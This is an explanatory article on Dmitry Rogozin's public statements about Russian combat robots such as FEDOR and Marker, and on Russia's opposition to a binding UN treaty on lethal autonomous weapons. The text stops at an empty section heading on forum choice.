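# Dmitry Rogozin's Statements on Combat Robots and Russia's Position on Regulating Autonomous Weapons

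## Rogozin's posts and how the UN talks on autonomous weapons work

Dmitry Rogozin (born 21 December 1963) is a Russian nationalist politician. As deputy prime minister from 2011 to 2018, he oversaw the country's defence industry and used the post to promote combat robots in interviews, speeches and tweets. During those years, diplomats in Geneva began to discuss whether international law should restrict lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the UN talks' name for weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Russia has attended since the first meeting and has opposed any binding treaty on these weapons. How much Rogozin's remarks reveal about Russian policy depends partly on what he had the power to decide, and none of his government posts put him in charge of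 Russia's diplomacy at the talks.

### Rogozin's career

Rogozin studied journalism at Moscow State University and later took two doctorates, one with a thesis on the philosophy and theory of wars, the other in weapons theory and military-technical policy. He sat in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, from 1997 to 2007, and in 2003 helped to found the nationalist party Rodina. These are the posts that bear on weapons or foreign affairs:

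| Dates | Post | Authority over weapons development | Authority over diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 – December 2003 | Chairman of the Duma committee on international affairs | None | Parliamentary oversight only |
| 2008 – 2011 | Ambassador to NATO | None | Yes, towards the alliance |
| From February 2011 | President's special representative on missile defence | None | Yes, in talks with NATO countries on that subject |
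| 23 December 2011 – 18 May 2018 | Deputy prime minister for the defence and space industries | Yes | None over the Geneva talks |
| 24 May 2018 – 15 July 2022 | Head of the space agency Roscosmos | Over rockets and spacecraft | Dealings with partner space agencies |
| Since 23 September 2023 | Senator for the Russian-occupied part of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region | None from the seat itself | None from the seat itself |

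Of Rogozin's posts, only the deputy premiership gave him a say over combat robots, and that say was limited to the firms that design and build them. The armed forces decide what to field, and the foreign ministry speaks for Russia in Geneva. His diplomatic experience concerned NATO, and his term as ambassador ended about two years before the CCW's members took up autonomous weapons. Press coverage could blur these roles. Eremenko (2014), in *Russia Wants In on a Killer Robot Future*, an article for The Moscow Times, introduced him as Putin's "special envoy" and only some paragraphs later as the deputy prime minister responsible for the military-industrial complex.

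Rogozin was also known for provocative remarks. In April 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions on Russia's space industry, he suggested on Twitter that the Americans send their astronauts to the International Space Station by trampoline. When he made threats about the station's future in 2022, Bill Nelson, then the head of NASA, dismissed them: "That's just Dmitry Rogozin. He spouts off every now and then." This history is a reason to treat his statements about robots with care, but not to disregard them, since as deputy prime minister he oversaw the industry he was talking about.

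### The Advanced Research Foundation

Rogozin's clearest institutional legacy in this field is the Advanced Research Foundation, a Russian state agency for high-risk military research. It was created in 2012, his first full year in the post, and Eremenko credits him with lobbying for it. It is nicknamed the "Russian DARPA" because its purpose is similar to that of the Pentagon agency, which funds research too speculative for ordinary weapons programmes. The nickname is not evidence that the foundation has comparable funding or results.

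In 2014, outside analysts disagreed about whether the foundation had any combat robots. Alexander Khramchikhin, of the Institute for Political and Military Analysis in Moscow, told Eremenko that prototypes might already be operating at its closed testing grounds. Another leading Russian analyst, who refused to be named, called the story nonsense. Military officials described more modest work on drones, where Russia lagged well behind the United States, and on an unmanned ground vehicle to guard nuclear missile silos.

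### Remote-controlled, supervised and fully autonomous weapons

The term "combat robot" covers machines with different degrees of autonomy, the issue at the center of the Geneva talks. PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a chapter from a Moscow think tank, describes a spectrum that runs from remote control through automatic and automated systems to full autonomy.

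A human operator aims and fires a remote-controlled weapon from a distance. The Predator drone, which the CIA has flown over Iraq and Afghanistan, is the familiar example. Such weapons are much older than the Predator. The Soviet Union fielded at least two battalions of remotely controlled "tele-tanks" in 1941, and few of the tanks lasted long.

A supervised weapon finds and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can step in. Some missile defence systems work this way, because an incoming missile leaves little time for a human to approve each shot. Specialists say the operator of such a system is "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where the weapon fires only after a person decides it should.

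A fully autonomous weapon operates with no person in the loop. A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it has something to attack. It is fully autonomous if its own sensors pick the target, but many loitering munitions wait for an operator on the ground to pick it, which puts them at the other end of the spectrum. A weapon's name is therefore a poor guide to how autonomous it is. As the PIR Center chapter puts it, autonomy belongs to a function, not an object, and a crew may be able to switch it on or off. A robot that drives itself across a field and then waits for a soldier to choose the target is autonomous only in navigation. The important questions for the talks are who chooses the target and who decides to fire, and an announcement that a vehicle is "unmanned" or "robotic" doesn't answer them.

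States have never agreed on how autonomous weapons must be to count as LAWS. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, which covers some weapons already in service. Other, narrower definitions distinguish autonomous weapons from merely automated ones, though many engineers doubt that there is a real distinction.

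*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a yearbook chapter for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, traces two disputes over how to define LAWS to states' own interests in how much a future agreement covers. India, Japan and Singapore want the term to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, because they fear that a looser wording would include guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could make the definition too narrow. In the second dispute, most states would drop the word "lethal", because the rules might otherwise not cover a weapon that maims people or destroys objects.

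Experts whom Eremenko consulted in 2014 knew of no military technology able to kill without direct human input. In 2016 fifteen states, including Russia, told the Geneva talks that LAWS did not yet exist. By November 2026 activists were saying that armed drones able to strike independently had been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) more cautiously described humans as still in control, if very remotely. A Russian minister who promised a fully autonomous weapon in 2014 was therefore promising something no army was known to have, apart from simple devices such as landmines.

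### Meaningful human control and Stop Killer Robots

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched in April 2013 by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, the Nobel Women's Initiative and others. It originally demanded a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Mary Wareham, then its coordinator, explained the reasons in Moscow in *Presentation to PIR Center Conference on Emerging Technologies* (Wareham, 2016). She argued that such weapons would probably break the law of armed conflict, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the crime because a court cannot punish a machine. She also argued that they would lack the empathy that sometimes stops soldiers from killing, and that it offends human dignity to let an object that cannot grasp the value of a life decide to end one, however accurate the object is.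 Wareham distrusted governments' assurances that they had no plans for such weapons, since these were unlikely to hold once someone argued that the other side was acquiring them. After the 2026 conference, the coalition published *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* on its website, where it now calls for new international law to ensure human control over force.

The campaigners' test is "meaningful human control", which requires a person to decide on the targets and the use of force in each attack. Wareham presented this as a way to get a ban without first defining the banned machine, because requiring human control rules out any weapon that cannot be controlled. She argued that treaty definitions come last, once states know what they want the treaty to do. Critics answer that states cannot sensibly negotiate over something undefined, and the PIR Center chapter agrees.

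The phrase is still in use, and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) included it in a warning to states during the November 2026 conference. Within the talks, a softer phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", has gained support. Under this wording, the control a weapon needs may vary with the setting, so a ship's defences at sea and a drone over a town need not face the same test. Most states accepted the wording in 2025, but Bruun and colleagues report a split over its legal force. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that existing law already implicitly requires human control, while the United States regards it as useful guidance on how to comply with the law.

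### The convention and the consensus rule

The CCW is a framework treaty whose bans and restrictions are in five protocols rather than the main text. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by wars. States judged all of these weapons excessively cruel or indiscriminate. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would legally bind the states that joined it. Campaigners often cite the laser protocol, which banned a weapon before any army had used it widely and took less than two years to negotiate.

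The treaty has 128 states parties, and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The rule is attractive for arms control because a treaty that the main military powers reject may not restrain the weapons that matter most. But it also tends to weaken agreements. The Associated Press report on the 2026 conference noted that any deal was likely to include only the limited terms that all parties could accept.

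States can also pursue the issue outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, decides by vote, but its resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does. States can also negotiate a treaty outside the UN with whichever states are willing, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bruun and colleagues found that most governments in 2025 still preferred the CCW, at least for now.

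### The talks from 2013 to 2026

The UN first took up autonomous weapons through its human rights bodies. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, recommended that states adopt national moratoria on the weapons. Twenty states responded at the Human Rights Council, and several suggested continuing the discussion under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). That November the CCW's parties agreed to hold a meeting on the subject.

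The first meeting, in May 2014, lasted four days and was informal, with no power to make decisions. Wareham later counted 87 participating countries, while Eremenko, writing the week of the meeting, put the number at 30. Two more informal meetings followed, in 2015 and April 2016. By September 2016, fourteen states supported a pre-emptive ban, up from five at the first meeting.

In December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference, one of the periodic meetings where the parties decide on the treaty's future work, created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The GGE is a forum of states, open to all the parties, and has led the treaty's work on autonomous weapons since 2017. Its mandate at first left every option open, including a ban and no action.

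Its main early product was a list of 11 guiding principles, agreed in 2019. One is that international humanitarian law, the existing law of armed conflict, applies to LAWS. This law requires those fighting to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm. Another is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine. The principles are not legally binding, and governments that want a treaty and governments that oppose one can both accept them.

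In November 2023 the parties gave the GGE a stronger mandate for 2024 to 2026, to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". They specified that this should not prejudge the instrument's nature, which left open whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" that he revised as discussions continued. Support grew for a two-tier approach that would prohibit LAWS that could not be used lawfully and restrict all others, but states did not agree on which weapons belonged in which tier. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 parties that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

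The General Assembly had meanwhile opened a second track with its first resolution on LAWS in December 2023. It adopted others in 2024 and 2025, the last by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. States could raise issues there that fit poorly in the Geneva talks, such as police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to armed groups. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that 163 countries voted for a further resolution on 29 October 2026.

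The GGE's mandate ran out that year, and the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what came next. Seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, had suggested 2028 instead. The conference overran by a night, and at 4:30 on the morning of Saturday 21 November the negotiators announced that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The experts are to report back in 2028. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, so the eventual rules could be binding or optional, and any one of the 128 parties can still refuse them.

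## What Rogozin said about combat robots

Rogozin spoke about combat robots at least five times between May 2013 and February 2023. He made most of these statements as deputy prime minister, but he no longer held a government post when he promised that robots would attack Western tanks in Ukraine. Several of the machines he talked about needed a human operator. When he hinted at more independent machines, he did not say who would choose the target.

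### Robots against terrorists, 2013

On 17 May 2013 Rogozin said that Russian experts were developing robots to neutralise terrorists and limit casualties in an attack. The robots could also help evacuate injured servicemen and civilians, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Russia developing anti-terrorist robots* (2013), which relays the state news agency RIA Novosti. He also mentioned other equipment for hostage crises, such as systems for seeing terrorists through obstacles and hitting them from far away without injuring the hostages. He was talking about counter-terrorism rather than war, and the likely users were the security services.

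Rogozin did not name a specific robot. Popular Science's *Russia Is Building Robots To ‘Neutralize’ Terrorists* (2013) noted that the defence industry had not revealed what the robots would be able to do or when they would enter service. The use he described does not require autonomy, since a robot can go through a door ahead of the police while an officer outside aims and fires.

Rogozin was more specific on 4 June, when he announced a laboratory for military robots at the Degtyarev arms factory in Kovrov. He also warned that the "battlefield robot" project carried serious development risks, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia to Build Military Robots Lab* (2013). The day before, defence minister Sergei Shoigu had admitted that the drones, ground robots and unmanned submersibles Russian industry was developing were inferior to foreign ones. About a year later Oleg Bochkarev, deputy chairman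 of the government's Military-Industrial Commission, said that a new robotics laboratory was "built and already functioning". The Moscow Times (2014) linked it to Rogozin's announcement, but Bochkarev gave no details of its location or work, so it is unclear whether it ever produced a robot for fighting terrorists.

The Advanced Research Foundation, the agency Rogozin had lobbied for, gave a better indication of the kind of machine Russia was planning. In August 2013 it agreed to fund a "soldier of the future" project at the Kurchatov Institute, a state research centre. A foundation representative said the aim was to move a person as far as possible from enemy fire while "giving him control of the robotic devices fighting for him", The Moscow Times reported in *Kurchatov Institute Developing Robot Soldiers* (2013). This describes remote control, and the foundation did not expect to put even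 that into practice until after 2020.

Rogozin's claims soon grew. At an arms fair in Nizhny Tagil on 25 September, he described a rearmament programme that would start in 2016 and develop robots for use on land, in the air, in space and underwater. The Moscow Times' *Rogozin Outlines Plans for New Weapons at Arms Expo* (2013) also reports his estimate that such advanced weapons would give Russian soldiers a five-fold advantage over potential enemies. The programme was a real plan, but his estimate was meant to promote weapons that did not yet exist.

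### "Delivering strikes on its own", 2014

In a March 2014 interview, Rogozin told the government daily Rossiiskaya Gazeta that Russia's projects included a remote-controlled android that could drive and shoot, and a combat system capable of "delivering strikes on its own". He did not elaborate on the combat system. Eremenko reported the interview in English two months later.

Those five words are probably the closest Rogozin came, as deputy prime minister, to announcing an autonomous weapon. A machine that delivers strikes "on its own" might search an area and pick its own targets, which would make it the kind of weapon discussed at the Geneva talks. But the same words could describe a missile that flies unaided to coordinates chosen by a person, or a vehicle that fights without troops beside it. Because the phrase is a translation, it is unclear from Eremenko's English which of these Rogozin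 meant. The phrase is a reason to suspect that Russia was interested in autonomous weapons in 2014, but it is poor evidence that Russia was building one.

The android that Rogozin described in March was very likely the humanoid robot later called FEDOR. On 6 June 2014, he said that the Advanced Research Foundation was creating a universal android platform that could surpass Western ones, according to Sputnik's *Russia's Androids to Surpass Western Alternatives* (2014). Work on FEDOR began that year with the foundation's backing, and the robot later drove a car and fired pistols.

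Nobody has publicly matched the strike system to a particular weapon. The Russian military was testing armed robots at the time, but the one it described in most detail was not autonomous. The Moscow Times' *Battle Robots to Guard Russian Missile Silos by 2020* (2014) covered a 900-kilogram vehicle with a 12.7-mm machine gun that could travel at up to 45 kilometres an hour and fight for ten hours. Dmitry Andreyev, the Defence Ministry's spokesman, called it a "remote-controlled firing system".

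### Too few soldiers and the nuclear button, 2016

On 28 October 2016 Rogozin met students and young scientists in the Siberian city of Tomsk. He told them that Russia's rearmament had so far relied on Soviet designs, and that these had reached their limits. According to TASS's *Russia stakes on intelligent weapons* (2016), he said the war in Syria had shown that "the future belongs to robotics and unmanned aircraft". He also argued that Russia's population is too small to defend so large a territory. "We are moving towards intelligent weapons because we need them," he added.

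This is the nearest thing to an argument in Rogozin's remarks on robots, and it supports autonomy more strongly than he may have intended. A remote-controlled robot protects its operator, so an army loses fewer soldiers over a long war. But the robot still needs the operator, and other people to transport and repair it. An army that replaces each rifleman with a robot and an operator therefore needs at least as many people as before. To cover more ground with fewer people, it would need each operator to handle several robots, which would then have to do more by themselves. They might only navigate by themselves and still wait for permission to fire. Rogozin didn't say how much autonomy he would allow, and "intelligent" could describe any of these arrangements.

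At the same meeting, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Deputy Prime Minister Rogozin Fears Robot-Launched Nuclear Strike*, he told the students that Russia's problem was that "man might give up the right to strike back to a machine", not that it would give in to NATO and the Americans. His fear was about nuclear retaliation. He considered Russia safe from a nuclear attack for the time being, but expected hypersonic warheads to change that soon. Presumably he meant that faster warheads would leave leaders less time to decide, making an automatic response more tempting.

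The two statements are compatible only because they are about different decisions. A government can want robots to help defend a long border and still insist that a person order any nuclear launch.

The reasons behind his statements are less consistent. If Rogozin's worry was that speed pushes people to hand decisions to machines, it applies to conventional weapons too, as supervised missile defences show. A shortage of soldiers creates a similar pressure. Yet Rogozin set no limit for a robot with a machine gun, and he proposed no rule even for nuclear weapons. His warning shows that he saw the danger of giving up human control in the most extreme case, but not that he supported human control over weapons in general.

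Other Russian leaders shared the broad idea that robots would matter more in war. In March 2018 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, listed robotic weapons among the main features of future conflicts. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) quotes that speech but also finds that Russian planners had not said precisely how much autonomy they were aiming for. It says they expected autonomy to grow gradually and to vary by function.

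The machines that Russian industry actually produced were modest and could do little about a shortage of soldiers. *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (Bendett, 2024) lists 13 unmanned ground vehicles that the military tested before the full-scale invasion of 2022, including robots for combat, mine clearing and firefighting. Operators controlled all of them from fairly close by, and many existed only as single prototypes. The Uran-9, a combat vehicle with a 30-mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, went to Syria in 2018 and performed badly.

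### FEDOR and the "Terminator" post, 2017

FEDOR, short for Final Experimental Demonstration Object Research, was called Avatar until October 2016. The Emergencies Ministry ordered the robot for a project named Rescuer, and the Advanced Research Foundation developed it with the company Android Technology. It was about six feet tall, weighed around 106 kilograms and could lift 20 kilograms. By April 2017 its developers had taught it to use a drill, put a key in a lock, screw in a light bulb and drive a car.

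That month Rogozin posted photographs and a short video of FEDOR firing a pistol from each hand at a target board. "We are not creating a Terminator," he wrote. He said they were creating artificial intelligence with practical uses in many fields. In another post he called combat robotics "key to making intelligence machines", including machines for aviation and space. He argued that shooting practice would teach FEDOR to set priorities and make decisions instantly.

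Rogozin denied that FEDOR was a killing machine and advertised it as a combat robot in the same week. IBTimes UK's *Terrifying robot trained to shoot using both hands is 'not a Terminator'* reproduces two of his original Russian tweets. On 13 April he wrote that FEDOR had shown it could shoot with two hands, and that work was under way on fine motor skills and decision-making algorithms. The next day he wrote "Russian combat robots are guys with an iron character"; the English-language press translated "iron character" as "iron nature". Neither tweet contains the sentence about the Terminator. Sulleyman (2017), in *Robot being trained to shoot guns is ‘not a Terminator’*, attributes that sentence to Twitter, while IBTimes UK mentions both Twitter and Facebook.

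It is hard to judge from a clip how much FEDOR decided for itself. The robot could copy the movements of a person wearing a special suit at a distance, and it could also carry out some tasks by itself in response to voice commands. In either case a human gave the instructions. Hitting a fixed board on a range requires steady arms and good aim, but it does not require a machine to tell a soldier from a civilian or to decide whether to shoot. The demonstration showed the robot's dexterity, and when Rogozin talked about decision-making he was describing what he hoped would follow.

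FEDOR never became a weapon, as far as is publicly known. In the week of the Tomsk meeting, Rogozin had said that androids would pilot Federation, a new spacecraft due to launch in 2021. According to press reports in 2017, FEDOR was expected to be its only passenger. The robot instead went to the International Space Station in August 2019, when Rogozin was running Roscosmos. The Debrief's *Russia Wants To Use Robotic Tanks To Combat Advanced Western Armor* calls the mission a complete failure. After more than a dozen failed attempts to switch the robot on, the cosmonaut Alexei Ovchinin suggested to mission control, "Maybe I should bash it with a hammer." Android Technology then dropped its plans to develop FEDOR for the station.

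### Marker and the Western tanks, 2023

Android Technology and the Advanced Research Foundation also built Marker, an unmanned ground vehicle weighing about three tonnes. Work began in March 2018, and the partners made five, two on tracks and three on wheels. Janes described it as a testbed for new technologies when footage first appeared. In firing tests near Chelyabinsk in August 2019, it tracked targets by itself and hit them, according to Army Technology. In 2021, several Markers drove through a forest to a chosen destination without anyone steering. Marker also patrolled the Vostochny spaceport as a security robot.

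Rogozin took up the Marker robot after he lost the Roscosmos job in July 2022. On 15 January 2023, by then leading the Tsar's Wolves, a volunteer group that set out to improve the Russian army's technology, he announced on Telegram that Marker would soon have its "baptism of fire" in Donbas, the region of eastern Ukraine where much of the fighting was taking place. Ten days later, the United States and Germany promised Ukraine Abrams and Leopard 2 tanks. Rogozin then wrote that everyone agreed the armed version of Marker "should be prepared for their destruction along with the crews".

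Rogozin did say that Marker would recognise and attack these tanks. Sputnik's *Russia Rolls Out Combat Robot to 'Detect and Destroy' Leopard 2* (2023) quotes him as saying that, once deliveries began, Marker would receive an electronic image so that it could "detect and destroy the US and German tanks with anti-tank guided missiles". He said its control system held a catalogue of how targets look in visible and infrared light, and could rank the targets by priority. The Debrief quotes him telling RIA Novosti that Marker "would be able to automatically detect and hit" the tanks.

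The reports leave unclear whether "automatically" covers firing as well as detection. In Sputnik's version, Marker detects enemy equipment automatically, but the article does not say who launches the missile. In RIA Novosti's version, the machine seems to do both, which would make it an autonomous weapon if no one had to approve the shot. Bendett, an analyst of Russian military robotics at the US research organisation CNA, wrote for the Modern War Institute in February 2023 that it was unclear whether an operator would drive Marker by remote control, choose its targets after it had driven itself into position, or only have the final say over targets it had selected. In Popular Science's *Russia’s robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool*, he said that Marker had limited autonomy in movement and target selection, but that its users would probably control it remotely to avoid losing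 it.

Rogozin was also describing a capability that did not yet exist. On 2 February he announced that the first four Markers had reached Donbas. In the same post, quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Former head of Russian Space Corporation sends Russian combat "robots" to Donbas* (2023), he said that his team was only starting to load the target images, work out the algorithms for fighting as a group and install the anti-tank weapons. His video showed two vehicles coming off trucks. Hauptman noted in *Russia Says It Will Fast-Track Testing of Tank-Killing Robot in Ukraine* (2023) that only five Markers existed, so four would have been most of the supply.

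There is no public evidence that Marker ever fought. Rogozin planned to try it first as a scout, using a drone on a power cable that would rise to 150 metres and, he said, see 15 to 20 kilometres. Bendett thought this much more plausible than fighting tanks, which would arrive with infantry and air cover. But in 2024 he found no follow-up in Russian state media or on the Telegram channels that had advertised Marker's arrival. As of May 2024 there was no further news from the front, although state media had claimed in late 2023 that future versions would draw on lessons from the war. Tests may have taken place in secret, but Bendett expected that any such tests were well controlled, because a vehicle of Marker's size would be an easy target for small attack drones.

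The ground robots that Russia did send into battle were smaller and cheaper, and people steered them. Volunteers designed the best-known, the Courier, which costs about $11,000. Several attacked Ukrainian trenches with machine guns in spring 2024, and footage from 29 March 2024 shows Ukrainian drones destroying some of them. Other robots carry supplies and wounded soldiers. In November 2026, deputy defence minister Anna Tsivilyova said that units evacuating the wounded would have all the ground robots they needed by the end of the year, according to RT's *Российские войска на 100% оснастят роботами для эвакуации к концу года* (2026). Rogozin had suggested using robots to evacuate the wounded in May 2013, and this has proved far more practical than using them to destroy tanks.

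### Drones and the UN talks

Rogozin's more recent statements are mostly about Ukrainian drones. On 18 June 2026, by then a senator, he called on Telegram for Russia's armed forces to destroy every site from which Ukraine launches them, according to Lenta.ru's *Рогозин призвал уничтожить все места запусков украинских БПЛА* (2026). In July, as commander of the special-purpose unit BARS-Sarmat, he showed how long-range Ukrainian drones are shot down. Блокнот's *Командир ЦСН «Барс Сармат» Дмитрий Рогозин показал, как сбиваются дальнобойные дроны ВСУ* (2026), which covered this, described the drones as having AI. He did not discuss how much autonomy Russia's own weapons should have in either case.

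Defence Minister Andrei Belousov told war correspondents in June 2026 that Russian drones use AI to navigate and to lock on to targets automatically, according to *Белоусов* (2026) in the business daily Ведомости. A drone can lock on to a target without having chosen it. An operator can pick out a vehicle on a screen and leave the drone to follow it, which is useful when jamming cuts the radio link during the last seconds of an attack. Belousov's description fits that arrangement but doesn't rule out a drone that finds targets by itself.

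The coverage of Rogozin's robots does not quote him on the UN talks or a treaty on autonomous weapons, though he may have discussed them elsewhere. Eremenko tried and failed to reach him for comment in May 2014, during the week of the first Geneva meeting. Konstantin Vorontsov of the foreign ministry spoke for Russia when it again rejected new limits on autonomous weapons on 16 November 2026, the day the review conference opened, as reported in АиФ's *МИД* (2026).

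## Russia's case against a binding treaty

Russia's diplomats began by warning about autonomous weapons. On 30 May 2013, when the Human Rights Council discussed Christof Heyns's report, the Russian delegation drew attention to his view that such weapons could have "serious implications for societal foundations, including the negating of human life". It added that in future the weapons could "significantly undermine the ability of the international legal system to maintain minimal legal ...", as Wareham reminded an audience in Moscow three years later. Rogozin had promised robots for use against terrorists less than two weeks before the Council's discussion, and he announced the Kovrov robotics laboratory five days after it.

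The delegation did not call for a ban, and it stressed the subject's complexity. Still, its statement differed greatly from Russia's later position. In its 2021 and 2024 papers, Russia maintained that existing law could deal with these weapons without any change, and it did not repeat the warning in either paper.

### How Russia defines LAWS

Much of Russia's case depends on how it defines an autonomous weapon. *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), a paper by the Russian Federation, quotes a broad definition then in use at the defence ministry. It covered unmanned equipment, other than munitions, that works by remote control, on its own or through a combination of both. Nearly every robot Rogozin promoted would have met this definition, but Russia cited it only as an example of how the term was used. It wanted the Geneva talks to discuss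 future weapons with advanced AI and to exclude both drones and the highly automated systems that armies already had.

In 2024 Russia sent the UN Secretary-General a much narrower definition, which describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as "a fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", meant "for carrying out combat and support missions without any involvement of the operator".

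The words "fully autonomous" and "without any involvement" exclude remote-controlled weapons and weapons that wait for a person's approval before they fire. It is unclear whether they also exclude supervised weapons, because Russia did not say what counts as involvement. In the same paper, Russia recommended that an operator continuously monitor such systems and be able to stop a mission. If monitoring counts as involvement, the definition excludes any weapon built the way Russia recommends. The more sensible reading is that the operator takes no part in carrying out the mission but can still stop it.

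The phrase "other than ordnance" excludes munitions such as bombs, shells and missiles. It seems to exclude loitering munitions too, even those that pick targets with their own sensors, which the ICRC would call autonomous weapons. This may be the most important practical difference between the two definitions, because both sides in Ukraine use one-way attack drones in large numbers.

The word "unmanned" in Russia's definition excludes a ship with a crew aboard, no matter how automatic its guns are. The phrase "combat and support missions" is broad enough to include an unarmed, driverless supply truck. Russia deliberately left choosing a target and opening fire out of the definition. It argued in 2018 that a definition based on these functions would cover weapons already in service and would imply that humans should take the functions back from machines.

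Here is how the definition applies to the machines Rogozin talked about:

| Machine | Unmanned, and not ordnance? | Combat or support mission? | No operator involvement? | A LAWS for Russia? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDOR | Yes | No, its developers built it for rescue work | No, it copied a person's movements or followed voice commands | No |
| Marker, with an operator steering it or approving each shot | Yes | Yes | No | No |
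| Marker, if it found tanks and fired on them without approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but nobody has shown that this version existed |
| The 2014 strike system, if it was a missile flying to coordinates set by a person | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
| The 2014 strike system, if it was a vehicle that chose its own targets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rogozin's descriptions of Marker and the 2014 system are too vague to show which of their rows applies.

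### The lack of working samples

Russia's first main argument was that there was nothing yet to regulate. In a paper for the GGE's opening session in November 2017, quoted in Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations*, Russia called the "lack of working samples" the main problem in the discussion. It argued that preventive bans were unjustified because humankind had only a rough understanding of these weapons. In 2018 it complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality".

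Campaigners wanted a ban precisely because the weapons did not exist yet, and their precedent was the convention's own protocol on blinding lasers. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised a different objection, telling Defense One that "it sure looks like Russian companies are racing to develop them". People at the session pointed to Kalashnikov, which was already marketing weapons with autonomous targeting and firing. The charge of inconsistency is fair, though an arms maker's advertising is no better evidence of a working weapon than Rogozin's tweets. Bendett thought some of the Russian uncertainty was genuine, because nobody knew how AI-driven robots would perform in battle.

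Russia had an answer of sorts, insisting that automated systems already in service are not LAWS. This makes its argument that no working LAWS exist very hard to refute, since Russia can describe any weapon that works as merely "highly automated". But the argument has also faded. In its 2024 paper, Russia calls it "common knowledge" that LAWS can outperform human operators, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there are no working samples.

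### Existing law and human control

The Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) opposes both a legally binding instrument and a moratorium, arguing that international humanitarian law already applies to every weapon. It holds the official who gives an autonomous weapon its task and orders its use responsible for the result. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful before they adopt it.

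Russia also argues that autonomy can protect civilians, because a machine does not make an operator's mistakes and is not affected by an operator's mental or physical state. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that there were still "no convincing grounds" for further restrictions.

One weakness in Russia's case is that outsiders can't check the legal reviews. Russia itself points out that Article 36 does not prescribe how a state should conduct a review or require it to publish the result. Russia opposes a mandatory international procedure and would accept only a voluntary exchange of good practice.

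Campaigners also doubt that existing law can hold anyone responsible. Wareham argued that a legal requirement of human control would solve this, because a court could convict a commander for using a weapon without that control. Russia replied in its 2018 paper that a machine finds and hits targets using algorithms a human gave it, so there is always a human behind it. That identifies someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't show that this person could have foreseen a particular strike, which would matter a good deal at a trial.

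Russia says it supports human control, but it wants each state to decide what form that control takes. The methods it accepts include limits on target types, area and mission length, as well as reliable design, operator training and checks on production. It rejects "meaningful human control" as a political phrase with no general relation to law. In Russia's view, an officer who confines a weapon to one valley for two hours and then leaves it alone has exercised control, even though no person chose the targets. Campaigners would not accept that as meaningful human control.

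In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge University's Central Asia Forum, tests Russia's argument against evidence from the war in Ukraine. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 there in 2025, 120% more casualties than the year before. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable, so the operator keeps control even under jamming and can call off an attack. Russian forces have used such drones to hunt civilians.

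This evidence undermines Russia's claim that states need only apply existing law in good faith. It is much less useful for judging whether full autonomy would make attacks more or less accurate, because people were steering these drones. It is also awkward for campaigners, since a human operator decided on each attack. A rule requiring human control does not restrain an operator who wants to kill civilians, although other laws already forbid such attacks.

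### Civilian technology

In its 2017 paper, Russia also warned that civilian and military autonomous systems use the same technologies, so restrictions on weapons could deprive people of the benefits of civilian ones. Russia has repeated the point in every paper since. The concern has some basis. Software that helps a delivery drone recognise a landing place may be close to what an attack drone uses to recognise a truck, and the campaigners originally demanded a ban on development as well as use.

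Many of the people who build the technology did not share this concern. By 2016 more than 3,000 AI experts had endorsed a pre-emptive ban, according to Wareham, and Google DeepMind had called for one in evidence to the British parliament. A treaty could also avoid most of the problem by regulating only the functions that select and attack targets, which delivery drones do not have. Russia refuses to define LAWS by those functions alone, which makes its objection harder to meet. In its papers of 2018, 2021 and 2024, Russia did not name any civilian research that a treaty would harm.

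### The choice of forum and the votes in New York

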